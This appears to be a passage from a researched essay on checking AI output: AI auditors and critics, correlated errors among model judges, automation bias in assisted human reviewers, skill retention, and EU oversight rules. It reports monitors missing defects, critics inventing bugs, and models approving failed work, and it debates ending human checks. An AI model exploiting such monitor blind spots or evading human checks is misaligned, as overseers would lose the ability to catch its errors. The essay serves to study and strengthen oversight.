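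Models also miss many silent defects in code. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had one model write short Python functions and collected 110 faulty versions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. An auditor model from a different company caught 10.7 percent of them in one reading. Eight separate readings together caught 30 percent, but they also flagged 16 percent of the correct functions. Telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the detection rate by 31 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 21.

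Some of the misses may have been unavoidable. Auditors from three model families never flagged 57 of the defects. For 44 of those, two AI raters later judged that the task description didn't make clear what the function should do.

The auditor's performance on scientific code depended heavily on its instructions. At first, the auditor flagged 88 percent of the defective programs and 69 percent of the correct ones, sometimes because a program for one step of a calculation didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task to focus on the single step, it flagged 73 percent of the defective programs and 36 percent of the correct ones. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, rose from about 0.7 to 1.0, still well below the 1.8 of the lawyer who caught 7 of 10 bad memos.

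### Critics that write for a person

A critic model lists possible problems for a person to judge. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

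CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited its comments, they caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They helped mainly by deleting comments, and they needed to understand the code to know which ones to delete.

AI critics now review much more than code, and they tend to notice different problems from people. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. About 25 percent of human comments concerned something missing, compared with 5 percent of AI comments. AI commented far more on formatting. Three AI reviewers given the same changes as people raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the 1,912 human concerns that experts had validated. These percentages measure how much the reviews overlapped, not how good the AI reviews were,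 because they exclude valid points that only the AI made.

Reviews of scientific papers show a similar division. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), AI wrote 61 percent of all comments, but people wrote 80 percent of those about a paper's novelty or overall contribution. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, but thought them more likely to contain technical errors. About 49 percent agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14 percent disagreed.

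In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54 percent of developers also said that AI code-review comments missed important issues at least half the time. A team can set its AI reviewer to comment more freely, but *CodeReviewBench* (2026) found that this also produces more suggestions that developers ignore.

### Looking up each claim

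A program can also split an answer into claims and compare each one with its source. Dong tested a simple version on scientific reports, in which every number had to match the file it came from. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results files or logs. It missed all 25 reports whose results files and logs contained the same wrong result as the report, because every number matched its source. A model that read the same 25 reports flagged 23 of them.

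Checking an answer by looking it up is harder when no single source contains it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, built a system that broke a model's answers to difficult questions into claims, searched the web for each claim and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet weigh the results. The system was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. Newer models would probably search better, but looking up the claims in an answer can't reveal what the answer left out.

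### When checkers share the same errors

Another method is to ask several models the same question and trust the answer if they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they make different mistakes.

Suppose a batch of memos contains 100 errors, and each of two checkers misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, the second checker misses a fifth of the 20 errors that the first one missed, so 4 get past both. If the second checker instead misses half of those 20, 10 get past both. The second checker is still useful, but two and a half times as many errors get past both checkers as would if their mistakes were independent.

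In the second case, the correlation between the two checkers' mistakes is 0.375. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured almost the same average, 0.391, among nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converted the correlation into a number of independent votes with the formula

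effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 are worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total above 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best model clearly beat the panel.

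People often disagree about these items too, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that even 32 models were worth about two votes when their judgments were scored as right or wrong.

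Using models from different companies reduces shared errors, but only partly. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ten judges still provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

Different kinds of checker may overlap less in the faults they catch. Dong planted faults in 140 datasets and checked them with both a model and a program that applied rules from the data's documentation. The program flagged 92 datasets and the model flagged 65. The two had 45 in common, and about 43 would be expected if they were independent. Together they caught 112 of the 140.

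People also make different mistakes than models do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. A person who judges independently can therefore give a more useful second opinion than a second model, even if the person is no more accurate.

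### People who check with an AI's help

AI assistance can weaken that independence. In an October 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict. They used two AI assistants. One, based on Sonnet, gave three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other, based on Gemini, divided the question into smaller ones and filled in answers where its confidence was high.

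| Human accuracy | Three possible answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Model wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Model wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Model right, change with help | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall scores barely changed, but people with an assistant were right much less often on the questions that the same model got wrong when it answered alone, which is where a human check is most valuable. Shi and colleagues call these results "observational condition comparisons", so other factors, such as differences between the groups of people, could explain part of the change.

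How people used the assistants makes the result plausible. On one set of questions about deception, when the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. On a set of questions about culture, the second assistant had already answered 96 percent of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of adding their own.

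In a July 2025 paper, Recchia and colleagues studied why people fail to correct an AI even when they have time to investigate. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. A participant who confirmed one of the AI's supporting claims could come to trust its conclusion even though another was false.

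Half of the participants also got a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4. The list didn't improve their scores, which averaged 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without the list. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73 percent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen one. Ten people are too few to show that working without an AI answer is better, but the AI's answers evidently didn't add much to 20 minutes of research.

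An earlier experiment in the same paper had a more hopeful result. Before discussing each question with an AI, half of the 192 participants read its arguments for both possible answers. They were no more accurate than the others overall, but they were more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

Spitzer and colleagues found that the format of an explanation affected radiologists in a similar way. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed it about 30 percent of the time, while those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed the first one 63 to 80 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of alternatives. But the 12-point benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant when they kept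 only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

Marking each answer with the model's confidence could help people choose which ones to check. Shi and colleagues measured how well stated confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet gave higher confidence to the right one about 73 percent of the time and Gemini about 68 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. A lawyer who checked only the low-confidence memos would find more errors than by checking the same number at random, but would still miss many in the memos with high confidence.

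### Who checks the checker

A junior lawyer who can't judge an AI's memo can't easily judge a second AI's opinion of it either. Asking a third AI about the second leaves the lawyer with the same problem. The regress ends when someone tests a checker on cases whose answers they know by other means, such as code with a planted bug.

Suppose a law firm tests an AI checker on 100 memos with a serious planted error and 100 sound ones. The checker flags 70 of the bad memos and 10 of the good ones. With 100 bad memos, the 70 percent hit rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If 2 percent of the firm's real memos contain a serious error, these rates give the following results for 10,000 memos.

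| | Wrong memos | Sound memos | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI checker flags | 140 | 980 | 12.5% |
| AI checker passes | 60 | 8,820 | 0.7% |

The checker reduces the chance that an accepted memo is wrong from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. But seven out of eight flags are false alarms, so an expert has to review about 1,100 flagged memos, instead of all 10,000, to find the real errors. In this example, premise 4 is partly false, because the AI replaces most of the expert's checking, though the firm still needs an expert for the rest.

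The test's value depends on its cases. McAleese and colleagues used both planted bugs, which were harder to find but less typical of a model's own mistakes, and real bugs, which were easier because a person had already caught them. Neither set contains the errors that everyone overlooks, which are the ones a checker is most likely to share with the model that wrote the work. The supposedly sound cases can also be flawed. In two of Dong's studies, some of the auditor's apparent false alarms turned out to be real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

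For each task, Barres and colleagues tested their checks on a model workday and about seven deliberately flawed ones. The model workday had to pass every check, and each flawed one had to fail the checks written to catch its flaw. Someone has to know the job well enough to think of such flaws.

Good test cases also still take a lot of human work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's biases can't cut the human-checked data needed by more than half.

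### Whether people should check systems that outperform them

If an AI is right more often than the person checking it, the person's changes may introduce more errors than they fix. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who consulted the AI got 71 percent of the questions right, but would have got 75 percent right by copying its answers. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

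*CoworkerBench* provides recent evidence for the view. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the simulated workdays themselves. Those working without AI fully passed 6 percent of their workdays, while GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68 percent of its tasks on a single try and did better than the professionals on every type of check. The comparison is unfair to the professionals, who were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than real time. They thought they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of 286 missed checks if they had been working in their own jobs. The average AI agent did no better than the professionals at protecting confidences and treating colleagues fairly.

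One reply is that a system can be better on average and still make mistakes that people would catch. In Shi and colleagues' study, unassisted people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 percent, compared with Sonnet's 65. But nobody has found a reliable way to know. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data and methods for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate source. This reply is a good reason to look for better ways of combining judgments, but it doesn't justify the checks people do today.

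A stronger reply is that doing a job and reviewing it are different tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra passed only half of its tasks on all three tries, and when models judged failed workdays without the checks, most of them approved the work. People who reviewed the finished work with the checks and plenty of time could identify the failures, even though other people did worse than the AI at the job itself. Some of the standards are also for people to set. For example, the company decides whether an advertiser can get an offer before the sales manager approves it, and an AI doesn't know the answer just because it is better at scheduling.

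The case for ending human checks is convincing when the checker knows less than the AI and approves or overrules its answers one at a time. It is much weaker when people set the standard, test the AI on known cases and review work where a mistake would be serious. Without tests on known cases, nobody could tell whether the AI still outperformed people after an update.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that human reviewers are commenting less on code in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. By June 2026, they made 36 percent as many comments per line on AI-assisted code as reviewers had made on code in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on code with no sign of AI use.

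*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer to approve simpler, lower-risk changes automatically and send riskier ones to engineers. Meta reports that the time spent in review fell by 35 percent. Engineers can focus on the changes where mistakes would do the most harm, but they get less practice on easy ones.

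## How checking skill can be kept and tested

Lawyers used to learn to check memos by drafting them, but they may not need to draft every memo to keep the skill. Gan and Gan suggest that simulations, exercises or some unaided work could replace much of the routine practice. They cite research in which medical trainees learned specific skills better from simulation with deliberate practice than from ordinary clinical training. There is little evidence on how much practice people need to stay able to check AI's work, but regulators in nuclear power and aviation have had to choose a minimum anyway.

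### Rules that require practice

The US federal regulation *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) requires a licensed operator at a nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 percent of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming, including a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers.

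An operator can spend those hours watching a plant that runs perfectly. Bainbridge had suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. According to Gan and Gan, the American rules instead add requirements to pass an operating test every year and to practise handling specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* lets pilots do this in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, with a simulated engine failure during one takeoff. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient, and the pilot needs that certification. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same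 recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes renewing landing practice in a simulator as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

Pilots can meet this requirement and still lose other skills. Three landings give them no practice at navigating without the computer, the task on which the 747 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues did worst. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, Gan and Gan report, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

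Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a landing approach by hand. The study was observational, so the pilots who had flown more recently may have differed in other ways. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a partner's thirty years of lease work will protect their skill indefinitely.

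Gan and Gan propose that organizations using AI copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without the tool, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the errors people must be able to catch instead of on a number of hours, which requires an organization to measure how well its people check.

### Testing people with seeded errors

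Real errors are often too rare to test people with, and some are never found, so an organization can plant errors instead. For example, a law firm might take 200 memos that experts have already verified and remove the controlling decision from half of them. Its lawyers would check some memos with their usual AI checker and others without it. The firm would have to count their false alarms as well as the planted errors they catch.

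The test measures only how well lawyers find the kinds of error the firm planted. They may also check more carefully than usual because they know they are being tested. To find out whether they are as careful in their normal work, the firm could plant a few errors there and remove any that remain before a memo reaches a client.

Half of the test memos are wrong, compared with perhaps 2 percent of real ones. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the hit rate in the test will probably be higher than the hit rate on real memos. The d′ score, which also takes false alarms into account, should carry over better to real memos, because in the visual-search experiments rarity mainly changed how much evidence people needed before reporting a target.

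The test also has to be large. In Gan and Gan's example, staff who catch half of all errors with a 5 percent false-alarm rate have a d′ of about 1.6. With 100 wrong and 100 clean cases, that score has a standard error of about 0.25, and so a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.5. Increasing the clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. The extra clean cases help this much because false alarms are rare, and measuring a rare event accurately takes many cases.

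Suppose a lawyer's hit rate falls from 70 to 50 percent over several years while the false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent, so their d′ falls by about 0.5. If the firm tested the lawyer on 100 wrong and 100 clean memos before and after, the margin of error on the change would be about 0.6, so even a loss this large could be due to chance. Each test would also take $8,000 of the lawyer's time, at $40 a memo. If ten lawyers checked 40 memos each instead, the margin of error on the change in their average score would be about 0.4. That is just small enough to detect a drop of 0.5, but the firm wouldn't know which lawyers had become worse.

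Testing the AI checker alone on the same cases shows whether people add anything to it. Gan and Gan's model adds up the squared d′ scores of independent sources. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it predicts the following results for their intermediate checker and its staff.

| Who checks | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 50% |
| AI checker alone | 80% |
| Both, if staff use the checker's evidence fully | 91% |

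Suppose the checker alone catches 80 percent of errors and staff alone catch half. If staff working with the checker also caught only 80 percent, they would be adding nothing. They might be deferring to the checker, or relying on some of the same evidence. An organization that tested its staff only with the checker would see the 80 percent and might never realize that they were adding nothing.

### Known answers in chemistry

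*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) applies a similar method to science. A chemistry instructor verifies a set of laboratory results and then makes copies of it, each with one fact changed. A checker who criticizes the original raises a false alarm, and one who accepts an altered copy misses an error. Because everything else stays the same, the instructor knows which fact the checker should have noticed.

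So far, Lavinda has used the method to test an AI. Each set of results gets a new conversation, in which the user takes three steps: asking the AI to calculate and evaluate the results, telling it that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what, and asking for a line-by-line audit. In a July 2026 trial, the free version of ChatGPT flagged three of five planted errors at the first step and the other two at the second.

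In one case, the AI recognized that the scale of the experiment was wrong but kept a conclusion that was true only at the old scale. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct results, although it calculated their yield correctly. The trial included only one correct set of results, so it can't show how often the AI would raise false alarms. Some of the altered copies also differed from the original in more than one way.

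Lavinda hasn't yet tested students with these cases, but a teacher could easily do so. Before using the AI, a student would do the calculation and predict what a competent checker should notice. This requires the chemistry the student is supposed to be learning, and the student can check the prediction against the verified answer. Such feedback can help quickly, as it did for the programmers who found more silent defects after seeing their first results.

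### Answering before the AI does

People can also practise during ordinary work by reaching their own conclusion before they see the AI's. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee general practitioners in Germany described forming their own diagnosis and then using a language model to challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

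Answering before seeing the AI's answer could help people catch errors now, preserve their skill for later, or both. Evidence on catching errors is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people before they can accept an AI's answer, for instance by making them commit to a judgment first. In single decisions, this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three forcing methods failed, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

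There is less evidence on how to preserve skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a study in which 552 American adults practised checking claims. One group saw the evidence and gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, a second saw the verdict first, and a third practised with sources but no AI. About eight days later, 474 of the participants took a test without AI, and those who had judged first showed no detectable advantage over those who had seen the verdict first. The odds ratio was 0.791, where 1 means no difference, with a margin of error from 0.624 to 1.002. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, and months of judging first might have a different effect from a short period of practice.

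How much thinking people do for themselves may matter more than when they see the AI's answer. In a logic-puzzle experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse after it was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning on their own than to how often they had asked for help. But they chose how much to reason, so the weaker solvers may have left more to the AI.

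Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested a way to change that choice. Their 704 participants practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without AI. During practice, most had an AI assistant that offered guidance and gave complete answers only when asked. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer, and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about 50 percent. For example, an increase of that size would raise a score of 60 percent to about 69 percent.

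The researchers also tried awarding 10 points for a correct answer reached with no AI or only general guidance from it, but only 1 if the participant had asked the AI for the complete answer. They found no evidence that the points changed either result. The message is the most encouraging of these methods because it is easy to add and leaves people free to use the AI as they like. But the experiment tested people's arithmetic after a practice session and did not test whether they could find someone else's errors months later.

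Answering first takes time, and people may dislike it. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), the benefits of cognitive forcing often come with lower usability and user satisfaction. People may also become attached to their first answer, as some teachers in the *EduPanel* experiment may have.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to select job applicants. Under *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since Pakistani doctors with 20 hours of training still followed ChatGPT's errors.

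The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A recruiter who has forgotten how to judge an application arguably lacks that competence. But neither article requires practice, a minimum number of unaided cases or a repeated test, so the employer might never find out. Gan and Gan also criticize the Act for not specifying how overseers should keep their competence when AI does the routine work.

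These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The regulation also weakened a broader duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organizations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

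More detailed rules could still fill the gap, because the Commission must issue guidelines on both articles. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on training material, testing for automation bias, and the competence of people who review biometric identifications, but none of its headings mentions maintaining overseers' skills over time. DIN, the German standards institute, accepted public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

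Competent overseers also need information about the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, warn that a company building a recruitment tool on another company's model may not get enough technical detail about that model. Employers may then struggle to oversee the tool, however skilled their recruiters are.

### The time that practice costs

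Unaided practice gives up some of the time AI saves, but the loss is small if a little practice is enough. Suppose a memo takes five hours to draft by hand and one hour to produce and check with AI. Over 100 memos, AI saves 400 hours. If the firm's lawyers draft ten of the memos themselves, AI still saves 360 hours, only a tenth less. If they had to draft most of the memos themselves, as some of Singh and colleagues' figures imply, there would be little reason to use the AI.

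Practice can also help check the AI's work. A lawyer who lists the main legal issues in a lease before opening the AI's memo can compare the two and notice issues that either the memo or the lawyer missed. This might take half an hour instead of five minutes, so the firm could reserve it for high-stakes memos, where an independent look is most valuable.

Keeping workers' skills up takes time, and it can also reduce the quality or quantity of their current work. Singh and colleagues point out that this happens when a worker who does the job less well than the AI is kept involved to build skill for later. In medicine, this could harm patients. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps more often with AI than before they had it, so scheduling days without AI to give them practice could mean missing growths. Simulators and recorded cases avoid this problem. So does having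 a radiologist read a scan alone and then turn on the AI, because the patient benefits from both.

Singh and colleagues mention requiring beginners to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they can use it. A junior lawyer might draft thirty leases before using the model. The firm would pay for those slow months, but the lawyer could then take the skill to a competitor. The firm may also lose clients to cheaper rivals long before its better checking becomes apparent. The minimum number of landings doesn't put an airline at this disadvantage, because all its American competitors must follow the same rule.
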